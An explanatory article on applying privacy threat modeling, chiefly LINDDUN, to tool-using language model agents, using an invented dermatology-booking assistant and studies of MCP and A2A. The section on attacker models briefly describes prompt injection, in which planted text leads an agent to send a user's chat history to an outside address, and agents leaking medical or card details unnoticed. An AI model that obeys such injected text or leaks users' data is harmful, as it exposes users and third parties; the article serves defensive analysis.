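# Privacy threat modeling for tool-using language model agents

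## What is privacy threat modeling, and what is a tool-using agent?

Privacy threat modeling is a structured way to use a model of a system to find how the system could harm the privacy of the people whose data it handles. Engineers ideally do it before they build anything, working from a diagram of the system. The best-known method is LINDDUN, from the Belgian university KU Leuven. Its developers had conventional software in mind, such as web portals and databases, where a designer decides in advance which data goes where.

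A tool-using agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions through tools such as a file reader or a browser. Nobody decides in advance which files it will open or which sites it will visit, so it is awkward to analyze with a method that starts from a diagram of the system. In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) write that LINDDUN was not designed with the architecture of generative AI systems in mind, and they offer an extension called LINDDUN4GenAI.

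### Why privacy needs its own method

Threat modeling began in security engineering. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Bellemans, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic way of working out what can go wrong in a system before anyone builds it. The usual security method is Microsoft's STRIDE, which has six categories of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst goes through a diagram of the system and considers which of the six could happen in each part.

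The privacy version keeps the same four guiding questions. MDN's *Privacy threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, lists them. They ask what the team is building, which problems could arise, how the team will respond to them, and whether it has done this well enough. The privacy version differs in whose losses count. The harms MDN lists fall on individuals: lost money or work, a damaged reputation, no longer being left alone, less freedom to think and speak without fear of monitoring, and physical danger.

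A secure system can still do all of these things. Security analysis mostly looks for someone who breaks in or exceeds their rights, but privacy harm may come from the organisation that runs the system, using the data as it planned to. Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* describes a company with flawless security that collects its users' location around the clock for a product that doesn't need it. In another example, from MDN, a web shop records every mouse movement and keystroke to improve its pages, and the recordings also capture sensitive searches and half-completed forms. Encryption and access controls would not help the shoppers much, since the people watching the recordings have permission to watch them.

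The remedies differ too. A firm can often deal with a security risk by passing the work to a specialist contractor, but this may make a privacy risk worse, because one more organisation then holds the personal data.

### How LINDDUN works

Deng and colleagues introduced LINDDUN as a counterpart to STRIDE in *A privacy threat analysis framework* (online November 2010, print March 2011). Kim Wuyts then tested and revised the method. The procedure in Wuyts's *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures* (2015) has six steps. The analyst draws the system, matches the parts of the drawing to the threat types, looks for and records concrete threats, ranks them, turns them into privacy requirements, and picks technical solutions.

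The drawing is a data flow diagram, which shows outside parties (users and other companies' services), processes that handle data, data stores, and the flows of data between them. Lines across the drawing mark trust boundaries, where data passes to a party or component under different control.

For the second step, LINDDUN originally used a table with a row for each kind of element, a column for each threat type, and a mark wherever that type of threat could affect that element. For instance, a process or a data store could suffer every type of threat except unawareness, while an outside party was open only to linking, identifying and unawareness. For each mark, the analyst consults a threat tree. The threat type is at the top, and the nodes below it, called threat characteristics, are more specific causes or conditions. Under unawareness and unintervenability, for example, one node covers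 people who cannot access their own data and another covers people who cannot have it corrected or erased. The analyst records each threat that applies and the assumptions behind it.

Analysts who take the elements one at a time can miss threats, as Sion, Wuyts and colleagues (2018) show with a simple social network in *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*. The network's database can return more than a request requires, and so identify the people in the records, but the requests going into it can also identify the person who is looking. An analyst who considers only the database, and not each flow in and out of it, may stop after finding the first problem. Sion and colleagues therefore go through the diagram flow by flow and check three places on each. At the source, a browser may send the same cookie to every recipient. In transit, the addresses on a message may show who is talking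 to whom even if nobody can read the contents. At the destination, the recipient may store more than it should. This approach led the method's own creators to change 16% of the entries in their table of where threats can arise.

Two variants, PRO and GO, are in common use. In PRO, the more detailed one, analysts work systematically through the whole diagram using the threat trees. Liao and colleagues applied PRO to a chatbot for a personnel department. Three threat modeling researchers listed the threats, and two industry practitioners reviewed the list. GO is a lighter variant for people without a background in threat modeling. It replaces the roughly one hundred end nodes of the trees with a deck of cards, 35 in the first version. A group draws the cards one by one. Each card describes a threat, where in a system it can originate, and questions for deciding whether it applies. A session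 takes several hours.

In early user studies of LINDDUN, groups of students were reasonably accurate in the threats they named but missed too many, and Wuyts lists low completeness among the method's shortcomings. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling* (Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial that went better, on an Austrian energy cooperative whose members share an electric car charger. None of the three analysts had used LINDDUN before. They had put a known flaw into the design, which sent detailed meter readings to an outside forecasting company with the meters' identifiers attached. Using the cards, they found this flaw and also threats they had not foreseen.

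However, they marked one whole category, detecting, as unassessable. Its cards had questions about status messages, whether outsiders could observe the communication, and traces left behind by deleted software, but the diagram contained none of this information. This is one case with three novices, but the difficulty seems likely to be worse for agents, where what an outsider can observe depends on what the agent happens to do.

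### The seven threat types

LINDDUN is named after the initials of its threat types, three of which concern what someone can work out about a person.

Linking means associating data or actions with one another to learn more about an individual or a group. A news site that uses one analytics identifier for its articles, forum and newsletter can build a profile of a reader who has never logged in. Identifying means learning who the person is. If a website publishes "anonymous" reviews with each reviewer's city, employer and posting date, anyone who compares these details with social media profiles can identify many of the reviewers. Both examples come from MDN. Detecting means deducing from observation that a person is involved in something, without reading any of the data. Open University describes a login page that shows "welcome back" as soon as somebody types in an existing customer's email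 address. Whoever typed it learns that the address's owner has an account there, which is sensitive information if the site is for dating or debt advice.

Non-repudiation is the threat type that puzzles people who come from security. To repudiate an action is to deny having done it. MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools* compares STRIDE and LINDDUN on this point. Under STRIDE, the threat is *repudiation*, as when a user deletes some data and can deny it because no log exists. Security engineers therefore want logs and digital signatures, which make denial impossible. LINDDUN treats the inability to deny something as a threat to the person. An ordinary example is a forum that keeps every post, edit and login under a member's real name, even after the member deletes the account. Open University gives a more serious example, in which a woman searches for abortion clinics where abortion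 is illegal and her search history is used as evidence against her.

Both positions are reasonable, and a designer may have to choose between them. Langthaler and colleagues found four of the five non-repudiation threats in the energy cooperative and accepted them all, because billing depends on records that nobody can dispute. They also quote LINDDUN's developers, who in 2014 thought non-repudiation was relevant only to niche applications such as whistle-blowing and electronic voting.

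Data disclosure means excessively collecting, storing, processing or sharing personal data. It includes data breaches but is much broader. For example, a contact form discloses data in this sense if it sends visitors' names and messages to an analytics company that has no use for them, even if the form sends them securely.

The last two types concern how an organisation treats people. Unawareness and unintervenability means telling people too little about how their data is processed or giving them too little say in it, as when an app sells data to advertisers without telling its users, or has no way to delete an account's data. Non-compliance means departing from law, standards or good practice in managing data. For example, a company might never delete former customers' records, so a breach would harm those customers too. Bellemans and colleagues call these two "soft" privacy threats and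 the other five "hard" ones.

Older publications use different names: linkability, identifiability, detectability, disclosure of information, and just "unawareness". Most of these differences are only grammatical, but the change from "disclosure of information" to "data disclosure" also widened the meaning. In 2018, Sion and colleagues still defined this type as an adversary learning the content of some item about a person, whereas the current definition doesn't require an adversary.

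### What an agent does

Suppose a user asks an agent to find last month's physiotherapy invoice and claim the money from her health insurer.

The loop starts from the context, which is the text and images the model has available when it chooses its next action. At first, the context contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the user's request and sometimes notes from earlier sessions. The model then produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search of the documents folder for "physiotherapy". The model cannot run the search itself, so an ordinary program around it reads the call, runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model runs again on the longer context and produces another call, this time to open one of the files. Later calls load the insurer's website, fill in a field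 and press a button. The loop ends when the model answers the user instead of calling a tool, or when the program or the user stops it.

Tools tend to return results in full. The search for the invoice may also return a letter from a divorce lawyer that mentions physiotherapy bills, and the letter's text then stays in the context for the rest of the session. The letter is task-irrelevant data, which is personal data the agent can see but does not need for the task. The agent also has to send the context to the model at every turn, and for most commercial agents the model runs on the servers of the company that operates it.

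Many agents also have memory, which is information they store and can use in later sessions. After the claim, the agent might save a note with the insurer's name and the fact that the user has a bad back. The detail about the user's back could appear months later in the context for a task unrelated to health.

An agent's access depends on the permissions its user or developer grants. An agent that runs under the user's account on a computer can by default read whatever the user can, including tax returns, photographs, bank statements and sometimes files containing passwords. A developer can confine the agent to one folder, but even that folder may hold other people's data, such as job applications or a child's school report. The data subject, the person whom personal data is about, need not be the agent's user and may not know the agent exists.

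A logged-in browser extends this to the user's online accounts. When someone signs in to a site, the site stores a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with each later request to identify the user. An agent that operates this browser doesn't need a password because its requests carry the same cookies. The user's mail service, bank and patient portal respond to it as they would to the user.

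Browsers do have a strong barrier between sites, the same-origin policy, which prevents a script from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port number in a web address, so different websites have different origins. A shopping site's script therefore cannot read the bank statement in the next tab, even though the browser is logged in to the bank. web.dev's *Same-origin policy* explains that without this restriction, a single compromised script could expose everything in a browser with many sites open.

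But the policy applies to scripts, not agents. An agent reads pages more or less as the user does, one tab after another, and the text of each goes into the same context. Once the bank statement and the shopping site are both there, no browser rule stops the model from typing a detail from one into a form on the other. A person with both tabs open could do the same, but her sense of what a shop should know usually prevents it.

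### When a flow of data is appropriate

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than as secrecy or control over one's data. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information comes from. *Privacy*, from the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives the example that many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company.

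Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Nissenbaum (2013) gives consent, sale, theft, confidentiality and a warrant as examples of such conditions, and regards the list as open-ended. All five parameters must be specified before anyone can judge the flow. In the insurance example, the patient sends information about her own treatment to her insurer, in confidence and for a claim. If the recipient is a shop instead, or the information is about her sister, the flow may breach a norm even though the agent performs the same action.

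The transmission principle is the easiest of the five to overlook. Nissenbaum argues that a street camera removes reciprocity, because passers-by can no longer see who is watching them. This is her reply to defenders of the camera, who may say that anyone can see people in public anyway. An arrow in a data flow diagram would hardly show this loss, because it has a sender, a recipient and, if the analyst labels it carefully, a type of information, but no standard place for the subject or the conditions of the transfer.

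Contextual integrity also disagrees in part with LINDDUN's idea of data disclosure, which depends on whether the data is excessive. Nissenbaum expressly declines to equate privacy with collecting as little data as possible. An agent that mentions a guest's birthday when booking a restaurant table shares more than the booking requires, but few people would call that a violation. A landlord's agent might assess a tenant more accurately with the tenant's medical records, but that would not make sharing them acceptable. An analyst who looks only for unnecessary data would flag the birthday and could miss the medical records.

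The theory has its own gap, which Nissenbaum acknowledges. Its norms refer to meaningful types of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary. Mouse clicks, motion detector readings and bare location coordinates appear to have no meaning by themselves, so the norms don't cover them, even where someone can later infer a diagnosis or a salary from them. The record of an agent's clicks on a website is this kind of data.

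## How do you map the data flows of an agent that chooses its own actions?

To apply LINDDUN to an agent, an analyst first has to diagram the agent's data flows. The fixed parts are easy to draw, but the flows that the agent chooses while it works are harder, as an invented example shows.

### An appointment-booking assistant

Suppose Ana asks an assistant on her laptop to book an appointment with a dermatologist. The assistant can read her home folder and operate her browser, which is logged in to her mail, bank and patient portal. It keeps a memory store on the laptop. The model runs on a model provider's servers, and the company that developed the assistant keeps a log of every step on its own servers.

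In a data flow diagram, the outside parties are Ana, the model provider and the clinic's booking site. The processes are the assistant program, which runs the loop, and the browser. The data stores are the home folder, the memory store and the log. Twelve flows connect these elements.

| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Assistant program | Her request |
| 2 | Assistant program | Ana | Questions and the final confirmation |
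| 3 | Home folder | Assistant program | Search results and file contents |
| 4 | Memory store | Assistant program | Notes from earlier sessions |
| 5 | Assistant program | Memory store | New notes |
| 6 | Assistant program | Model provider | The context |
| 7 | Model provider | Assistant program | The next tool call |
| 8 | Assistant program | Browser | Commands to load, click and type |
| 9 | Browser | Assistant program | Page text and screenshots |
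| 10 | Browser | Clinic's site | Page requests, cookies and form entries |
| 11 | Clinic's site | Browser | Pages with free appointment times |
| 12 | Assistant program | Log | A record of each step |

Three trust boundaries separate the laptop from the model provider, the clinic and the developer's log. Flows 6, 7, 10, 11 and 12 each cross one of them.

Another analyst could reasonably draw the system differently. Onofri's (2025) talk for the web standards body W3C, *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers*, includes the model's training data and the infrastructure that stores it. The talk also distinguishes current agents that send a query to a search engine and summarize the results from those that operate a browser and navigate from page to page. If Ana's assistant only searched, a search company would learn that she wants a dermatologist and the clinic might learn nothing, so flows 10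 and 11 would have different destinations.

### One flow through LINDDUN PRO

With PRO, the analyst checks each flow at its source, in transit and at its destination, using the mapping table and the threat trees. Two tools automate parts of this. *PILLAR* (Mollaeefar, Bissoli and Ranise, 2024) describes one in which a language model does the analysis. The user picks a flow and one or more threat types and describes the data, and the tool returns a probable threat for each of the three places, with the tree node it comes from. *Uma Ferramenta Semi-Automatizada de Detecção de Ameaças à Privacidade com LINDDUN PRO* (Mendes and Medeiros) describes a tool that uses fixed rules. The analyst answers yes-or-no questions based on the threat trees, and the tool can identify up to 45 threats.

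Flow 6 runs from the assistant program to the model provider. The assistant has searched the home folder for "dermatologist" and found Ana's referral letter and an email she saved about her brother's skin cancer. Both are now in the context.

At the source, the threats come from sending the data. Every call carries Ana's account identifier, so the provider can connect this booking with her other requests (linking). The referral letter has her name and date of birth (identifying). The call is also evidence that she was looking for a dermatologist that day, which she could not easily deny later (non-repudiation). Its arrival alone reveals that she uses the assistant (detecting). The call also includes the brother's diagnosis, which the booking doesn't need (data disclosure). If the developer has no lawful basis for sending his health data to another company, that is non-compliance.

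Encryption hides the text of messages in transit but not their addresses. If Ana is on the office network, her employer can see that she is using the assistant and perhaps link several sessions by their timing. A captured copy of the traffic would be evidence that the communication took place. The analyst also has to consider identifying and data disclosure, in case the encryption is missing or badly configured.

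At the destination, the provider may combine the context with other data it has on Ana, work out who she is even if the program removed her name, and keep a record of what she asked. Ana may not know how long the provider keeps the text, and her brother doesn't know that it has any of it (unawareness). Keeping the text longer than the contract allows would be non-compliance.

The brother is not part of any of the twelve flows. LINDDUN can handle this case because, as Sion and colleagues point out, the threatened person need not be involved in the interaction. They add that the participants in a flow can all contribute to a privacy threat even if no attacker controls any of them, as happens here.

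With twelve flows, three places and seven threat types, the whole diagram has 12 × 3 × 7 = 252 cells to check. The mapping table rules out some of these. For example, detecting does not need to be checked at a destination, because an element that only receives data cannot reveal that a record exists. In the table that Sion and colleagues published in 2018, six threat types remain at the source of every flow and five in transit. At the destination, four remain if it is a process and five if it is a data store or an outside party. In Ana's diagram, seven flows end at a process and have 15 cells each, and the other five have 16 each, which leaves 7 × 15 + 5 × 16 = 185 cells.

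A present-day analysis may give a somewhat different total. Mendes and Medeiros say that PRO has a new mapping table and updated threat trees with criteria for judging whether a threat applies. Data disclosure is a likely place for a change, because the 2018 table does not mark it at an outside party's end and the type has since widened to include excessive storage.

Checking 185 cells is tedious, and a tool like PILLAR could make it much less work. But neither a tool nor an analyst can check a flow that is missing from the diagram.

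### Paths that are missing from the diagram

In Onofri's example, someone wants to add Barcelona's public holidays to a work calendar. She could look them up on the Catalan government's website and type them in, or write a script to do it. She would have to name both sites in the script, so an analyst could draw the data flows from the code. With an agent, she writes one sentence, and the agent finds a source for the holidays itself.

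Ana's diagram has a similar problem. It shows the clinic's site as the only website, but the browser can open any site and is logged in to several. The assistant can read from at least five sources: the home folder, the memory store, the mail account, the bank account and the patient portal. It can send data to at least eight recipients: the model provider, the developer's log, the clinic, a search engine, a map service, a doctor review site, a second clinic, and anyone with an email address. Since everything passes through the same program, data from any source can reach any recipient, so there are at least 5 × 8 = 40 possible paths. The diagram includes two of the sources and three of the recipients, so it shows only six of these paths.

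In general, the diagram of an agent with *m* sources and *n* recipients needs about *m* + *n* arrows, but data can take *m* × *n* paths. If Ana's assistant discovers one more website, the diagram needs one more recipient, but there are five more paths, one from each source. A shell makes this worse because it is a tool that runs any command the model writes. It can read, change and upload files, so a single arrow from the program to the shell may represent most of what the computer can do.

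Adding the missing arrows would help, but an analyst using PRO could still overlook a bad path made of acceptable flows. Suppose the clinic's form has a box for "other information" and the assistant enters Ana's income from her tax return. The data takes flow 3 from the home folder to the program, flow 8 to the browser and flow 10 to the clinic. Each flow has a legitimate purpose, and the analyst examines each one separately. PRO's 2018 table has no row for a flow from a data store to an outside party, because data has to pass through a process on the way. An attentive analyst may well notice the problem, but no step of the procedure requires her to consider whether a dermatologist should have Ana's income.

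Sion and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that some threats cannot be tied to a single element or interaction, such as an observer who detects something about a person by timing a request from end to end. Such threats may be the exception in conventional software, but most of the interesting threats in an agent seem to be of this kind.

The second difficulty is that Ana's tax return, her referral letter and her bank's web pages can end up together in the context, which is a single text. The diagram doesn't show this mixing because it happens inside the circle for the assistant program.

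The analyst could draw the context as a separate data store, but would then have to label the arrows that leave it. After *t* tool calls, the context contains the starting text and the results of all *t* calls, unless the program has shortened it. The only safe label for flow 6 is therefore "anything the assistant has read so far". The flow also repeats with each model call, so if a session has twelve model calls and the brother's email arrives after the third, the program sends the email to the provider nine times. A diagram with one arrow labeled "context" is correct, but it doesn't show which data the program sends or how often.

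### Possible repairs

The analyst can draw what the developer permits the agent to do instead of predicting what it will do. *A Methodology for Systematically Including Semantic Information in Threat Modeling and Analysis* (Legien, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has a suitable notation. The analyst labels data and elements, then writes rules about which data must never reach which elements. One of Legien's examples is a rule that raw data never flows to a location outside the EU. For Ana, the analyst could label the tax return "financial" and the clinic "healthcare", with a rule that financial data never flows to a healthcare recipient. Software then carries the labels along the arrows and reports each violation. The check covers whole paths, so it would find the tax return that PRO can miss.

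An agent can pass on anything it has read, so Legien's software would have to assume that every label that enters the program leaves it by every exit. It would then report a violation wherever a rule forbids one of the 40 paths. This is accurate as a worst case, but it doesn't show which violations are likely. The software also converts the diagram into a graph without loops before checking it. An agent runs in a loop, so the analyst would probably have to write out a fixed number of turns.

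The rules become more useful if the developer enforces them, for instance by blocking every website except the clinic's and keeping the assistant out of the folder with the tax returns. The diagram is then accurate because the software prevents any data flow that the diagram leaves out. But the assistant also becomes less useful to Ana, because it can't find her a dermatologist whose site isn't on the approved list.

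Rules of this kind also miss many threats. Legien could translate only about half of LINDDUN's threats into them, or 70% of those at the ends of the trees. In a user study with too few participants to be conclusive, the method seemed to save a good deal of time but miss most of the threats, which would make it a poor choice for anyone who wants a complete list.

Another fix is to draw one diagram per task. Open University's *What is Threat Modeling?* similarly recommends starting with one simple diagram and moving any part that gets too messy into a second one. A diagram for "book a medical appointment" can leave out the bank, so an arrow from the bank to the clinic would be easy to spot as a mistake. The work grows with the number of tasks. Twenty tasks the size of Ana's would have 20 × 185 = 3,700 cells, and people constantly think of new things to ask an assistant.

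The tasks also share a memory store, so their diagrams are not independent. While booking the appointment, the assistant might save a note that skin cancer runs in the family. Months later, when Ana asks it to fill in an application for life insurance, the note comes back into the context. An analyst who checked the two tasks separately would find both the saving and the retrieval reasonable, and could miss that together they can carry the family's medical history from the booking task to the insurer.

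Finally, the developer can record the flows at run time and draw the diagram from the recording. The program already handles every tool call, so it can save the tool, the inputs, the result and the recipient. The recording will include the map service and the review site that nobody expected. This is the only one of these repairs that shows what the agent does, including what websites could learn from its visits.

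But the recording can only be made late, because it needs a working agent and preferably test data that belongs to no real person. It also covers only the runs someone has tried. As Onofri notes, a system that contains a language model may respond differently to the same input, so ten clean bookings don't guarantee that the eleventh will be clean. A search of the record for known personal data can miss a paraphrase, such as "family history of melanoma" in place of the brother's email. And a complete recording is a large new store of personal data, with its own linking and non-repudiation threats.

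For a general assistant, enforced limits are probably the best starting point, since they are the only approach that also holds for runs nobody has seen. Recordings can then show what the agent does within those limits, and separate diagrams make sense for a few sensitive tasks. None of these approaches covers what a recipient can infer from data it was supposed to get. *Information Inference Diagrams* (Rehms, Köpsell and colleagues, 2024) proposes another kind of diagram for inference, which analysts can use alongside data flow diagrams.

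### A case with fixed flows: fraud detection

Researchers at KU Leuven have applied LINDDUN to a chatbot and a multi-agent assistant. *Privacy Threats in MCP and A2A* (Elshout, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, analyzes the connections between agents in detail. It examines two protocols, which are sets of rules for how systems exchange messages.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data sources. Developers previously had to build and maintain a separate connection for each source. With MCP, an agent can reach any number of sources in a single session through one standard interface. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other, so that one can hand a task to another, even at a different company. In Ana's case, MCP could connect the assistant to her home folder, and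 A2A could connect it to the clinic's booking agent if the clinic had one.

LINDDUN requires a diagram of a concrete system, so Elshout invented one in which agents at a bank and a card network exchange information about suspicious payments and decide whether to approve each payment, decline it or pass it to a human analyst. He chose this case because it uses both protocols, and uses each one both within an organisation and between two organisations. The diagram has three agents, five data stores, four outside parties, eighteen flows and two trust boundaries between organisations.

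The analysis produced 54 threat entries, an average of three per flow. Elshout describes eight in detail and considers whether each comes from the protocols or from the fraud detection system. He attributes two to the system, because they concern cardholders' exclusion from a process that judges them, and two more partly to each. He calls the remaining four protocol-inherent, meaning they would appear in any faithful use of the protocols, in any sector.

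Two of these four come from MCP. An MCP session has a persistent identifier, which links all the tool calls in that session to the same cardholder. A bank may have deliberately kept its transaction records apart from its identity records, but the session logs now connect them. The agent also receives the full responses from all the data stores it queries, and these mix, as in Ana's context, to form a profile more sensitive than any one store.

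The other two come from A2A. Each task one agent gives another leaves permanent records on both sides, and neither organisation can remove the other's copy. This is a non-repudiation threat to the cardholder, who can't access either copy. A2A also passes the full assessment record to the receiving agent by default, even if that agent needs only a small part, and has no built-in way to restrict what it passes.

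"Protocol-inherent" seems too strong for some of these threats, because the protocols allow excessive data sharing but don't require it. The bank could write a database tool that returns only "matches" or "does not match", or have its agent send the card network a risk score without the evidence. The protocols make it easy to share too much, and developers in a hurry will often do so. The session identifier and the double records are better examples of threats that come from the design itself.

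Elshout also finds that severity depends less on which protocol carries the data than on whether the data crosses from one organisation to another. This is plausible, because the bank can correct or delete what its own agent has collected but has no authority over what the card network does with its copy. The evidence is limited, though, because Elshout had no operational data from a real system. He had to judge the likelihood and impact of each threat himself and combine them into four priority levels, so the scores would reflect any existing belief that sharing data with another company is worse.

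The finding still helps in deciding where to begin. In Ana's diagram, the five flows that cross a trust boundary account for 78 of the 185 cells. An analyst with little time could check those flows first, starting with the one to the model provider because it carries the whole context at every turn.

Perhaps the most important result is a chain of three threats. MCP brings the cardholder's data together at the bank's agent, A2A carries the combined profile to the card network, and the network's agent can then re-identify the cardholder by comparing the profile with its own data. Elshout concludes in the thesis's abstract that assessing flows one at a time misses risks that arise only when flows combine. He found the chain with LINDDUN by comparing threats across the diagram, but PRO has no rule for making such comparisons. All the flows in his diagram were known in advance, so the difficulty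 of analyzing paths doesn't depend on an agent's freedom to choose its actions, although that freedom makes it much worse.

Elshout's thesis is careful work, and seven experts he interviewed recognised all eight threats as realistic. However, all seven worked at Avanade, where he was an intern, and recognising a threat as realistic is weaker evidence than observing it. The interviews also cannot establish how many threats are missing from the 54. Elshout also spoke to Kim Wuyts, who led LINDDUN's development and indicated that the protocols' sessions and tasks correspond to elements LINDDUN already uses. This supports his use of the method, but not the individual threats. The analysis covers MCP's March 2025 revision and A2A's version 0.2.5, and both protocols have changed since.

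The larger limitation, which Elshout states himself, is that he analyzes only the flows in his diagram. He excludes tool calls that an agent may make without anyone having specified them, because a static diagram cannot represent them, and he also excludes inference and the effects of earlier sessions. He says that all of these require methods beyond LINDDUN. For agents that follow a fixed workflow, as many business systems do, the thesis is good evidence that LINDDUN finds real design problems. But Ana's assistant chooses its own websites and remembers her brother's illness, so much of what could go wrong with it falls under these exclusions.

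## How much of an agent's threat list fits the existing categories?

Liao and colleagues at KU Leuven and Huawei listed 98 privacy threats for an assistant made up of several agents. Of these, 89 (91%) were based on threat characteristics that LINDDUN already had, and the other nine needed one of the characteristics the team had added for generative AI. The eight main threats in Elshout's fraud-detection analysis also all fit under five of the existing threat types.

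These results suggest that the seven types are broad enough for agents. They don't show that an analyst using LINDDUN would find the ways agents actually leak data, because the analysts in both studies used LINDDUN to draw up their threat lists.

### Six kinds of leak in the research literature

Liao and colleagues reviewed published attacks on generative AI and then analyzed a chatbot, looking in both for threats that LINDDUN lacked. They added those threats to create LINDDUN4GenAI, then tried it on the agent assistant. Their counts come from a March 2026 preprint. According to Bellemans and colleagues, the study has since appeared at SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security, as *AI've Got a Bad Feeling About This*.

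The review covers 65 papers. Some came from a search of 13 academic venues for papers from 2023 to 2026 whose abstracts contained "privacy" and either "language model", "generative model" or "LLM". Others came from the references in recent surveys, with no limit on date, and some prominent papers were added by hand. The review sorts the papers into six "common attacker models" according to what information leaks and who exploits the leak.

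| Attacker model | What happens | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| User-to-system | The system collects or infers more from a user's input than the user meant to give | 13% |
| System-to-user | A user gets training data, other people's logs or hidden instructions out of the system | 45% |
| Pre-training to fine-tuning | A company that trains an existing model further recovers data from its original training | 13% |
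| System-to-agent | A compromised model inside an application extracts that application's data | 4% |
| Agent-to-system | An agent exposes a user's files, logs or conversations to outside systems, tools, other agents or attackers | 13% |
| Residual leakage | Someone with access to the model's internal computations reconstructs personal data from them | 24% |

The 13% for pre-training to fine-tuning is probably an error. Liao and colleagues cite two papers for it, the same number as for system-to-agent leakage, which they list at 4%.

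Agent-to-system leakage is the attacker model that matters most for an assistant like Ana's. The term "attacker model" is slightly misleading, because Liao and colleagues include agents that expose data through a malfunction or poor design, with nobody attacking. One of their examples is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that the agent will read, and the agent treats the text as an instruction, perhaps to send the user's chat history to an outside address. In another, an agent with access to medical details, a calendar and credit card numbers passes some of this on without the user's knowledge. They also include attacks on an assistant's document store, in which someone uses a carefully worded question to find out whether the store contains a particular document.

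Liao and colleagues then compare each attacker model with the seven threat types. When an agent leaks data to another system, the data's style or context may let the recipient connect it with other data about the same person (linking). The agent may pass on a name, or a combination of details that points to one person (identifying). Someone who sees which files the agent opens, or reads its logs, can deduce what the user was doing (detecting). Users may not understand how the agent handles their data (unawareness).

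The other three types can also apply. If Ana's assistant types her brother's diagnosis into the clinic's booking form, that raises the same threats of data disclosure, non-repudiation and non-compliance as sending the diagnosis to the model provider. A single action can therefore produce an entry under each of the seven types, so a list of 98 threats may cover far fewer than 98 different things that can go wrong.

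Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the keywords for their review may have missed recent attacks described with terms like "data exfiltration" or "AI agents". They cite only eight papers for agent-to-system leakage, compared with 26 for system-to-user leakage. They also kept only papers that spell out a threat model or the assumptions behind an attack, which may have excluded research on agents that leak by mistake, although the review does include some.

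The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) note that much existing research concerns malicious actors who extract data, but agents may also expose data in routine use. An agent can take an action nobody intended or fail to recognise that some data is sensitive, and such mistakes may be common.

### The chatbot and the assistant

The chatbot in the second stage answers employees' questions for a personnel department, such as how many vacation days someone has left. It accepts text and speech, checks who is asking, and can search company documents and the internet. Liao and colleagues listed 127 threats for it. For example, employees who don't know what information the chatbot needs may tell it too much. An outside AI company that receives the queries could build a profile of each employee and use it for advertising. If the logs keep voice recordings along with session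 identifiers, an employee who asked about something sensitive cannot plausibly deny having asked.

After these two stages, Liao and colleagues left linking, identifying, non-repudiation and detecting unchanged. They added nine characteristics to the other three threat types, to cover problems such as manipulation of the user and personal data that a model invents.

The assistant in the third stage is much closer to Ana's. One agent runs on the user's phone or laptop, where it operates the screens of other apps or sends them commands directly. It works with agents in the cloud that query outside services. Together they book travel, order food, write messages and keep memories about the user. As with the chatbot, three threat modelers drew up the list and two industry practitioners reviewed it, but this time they used the extended framework. The team needed no further characteristics, though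 it added 36 examples about agents to the knowledge base.

Liao and colleagues conclude that they were right to refine an existing framework instead of building a new one for AI. This is sound as a practical argument. Most threats to an agent, such as logs that keep too much or identifiers that connect one session with the next, are also threats to ordinary software, and listing them all again under new names would be wasteful. Teams that already use LINDDUN can also keep their procedure.

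### Problems with the 91% figure

The percentage is much weaker as evidence that LINDDUN finds most of what can go wrong with an agent. The three analysts went through the characteristics of the framework they were validating and recorded the threats that these brought to mind, so they were unlikely to list a threat that had no place in the framework. One would expect this procedure to produce a high percentage even if LINDDUN missed half of an agent's real leaks.

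The analysts looked specifically for gaps in the framework, and the two practitioners, who build this kind of assistant, could have pointed out omissions. But the practitioners reviewed a list of 98 threats rather than writing their own, and a reviewer is more likely to notice a wrong entry than a missing one. Liao and colleagues name their reliance on LINDDUN's own threat knowledge as a limitation and say that the literature review compensates for it. The review helps with attacks on chatbots, where the literature is large, but it covered little work on agents.

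The analysis of the assistant also left out interactions already analyzed for the chatbot and interactions unrelated to generative AI, such as telemetry (usage data that software sends to its maker). The effect on the result is unclear. Invented facts and manipulation arise mostly in conversation with the user, so a complete analysis might find a larger share of threats that need new characteristics. Including telemetry would lower that share because its threats are conventional.

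The count also treats all threats as equal. PRO goes through a diagram flow by flow, so an account identifier that links a user's sessions can appear once for every company that receives it. If 30 of the 89 conventional threats were repeats of this kind, removing them would raise the share of the other nine from 9% to 13% (9 of 68), even though the assistant hadn't changed. A developer would care more about whether one of the nine is the worst threat on the list than about their share of it.

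Perhaps the most serious problem is that threats fit the categories too easily. Non-compliance is so broad that it is hard to think of a leak that would not fit. Once Ana's assistant has typed her brother's diagnosis into the booking form, anyone can classify the event as data disclosure, but that does not show that an analyst would have anticipated it. She might have written "the assistant may send the clinic more data than necessary", which is true of nearly every agent and gives the developer very little information.

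Liao and colleagues added 36 new examples to help analysts translate general characteristics into threats to their own systems. This suggests that the characteristics alone were not enough to bring these threats to mind.

A broad category can also group threats that need different remedies. Bellemans and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original study, describe a personnel chatbot that makes up a statement about an employee. At the top level, this is data disclosure, like a database leak. But the model generated the statement, so there is no record to protect, and the usual advice to collect fewer attributes does not prevent it.

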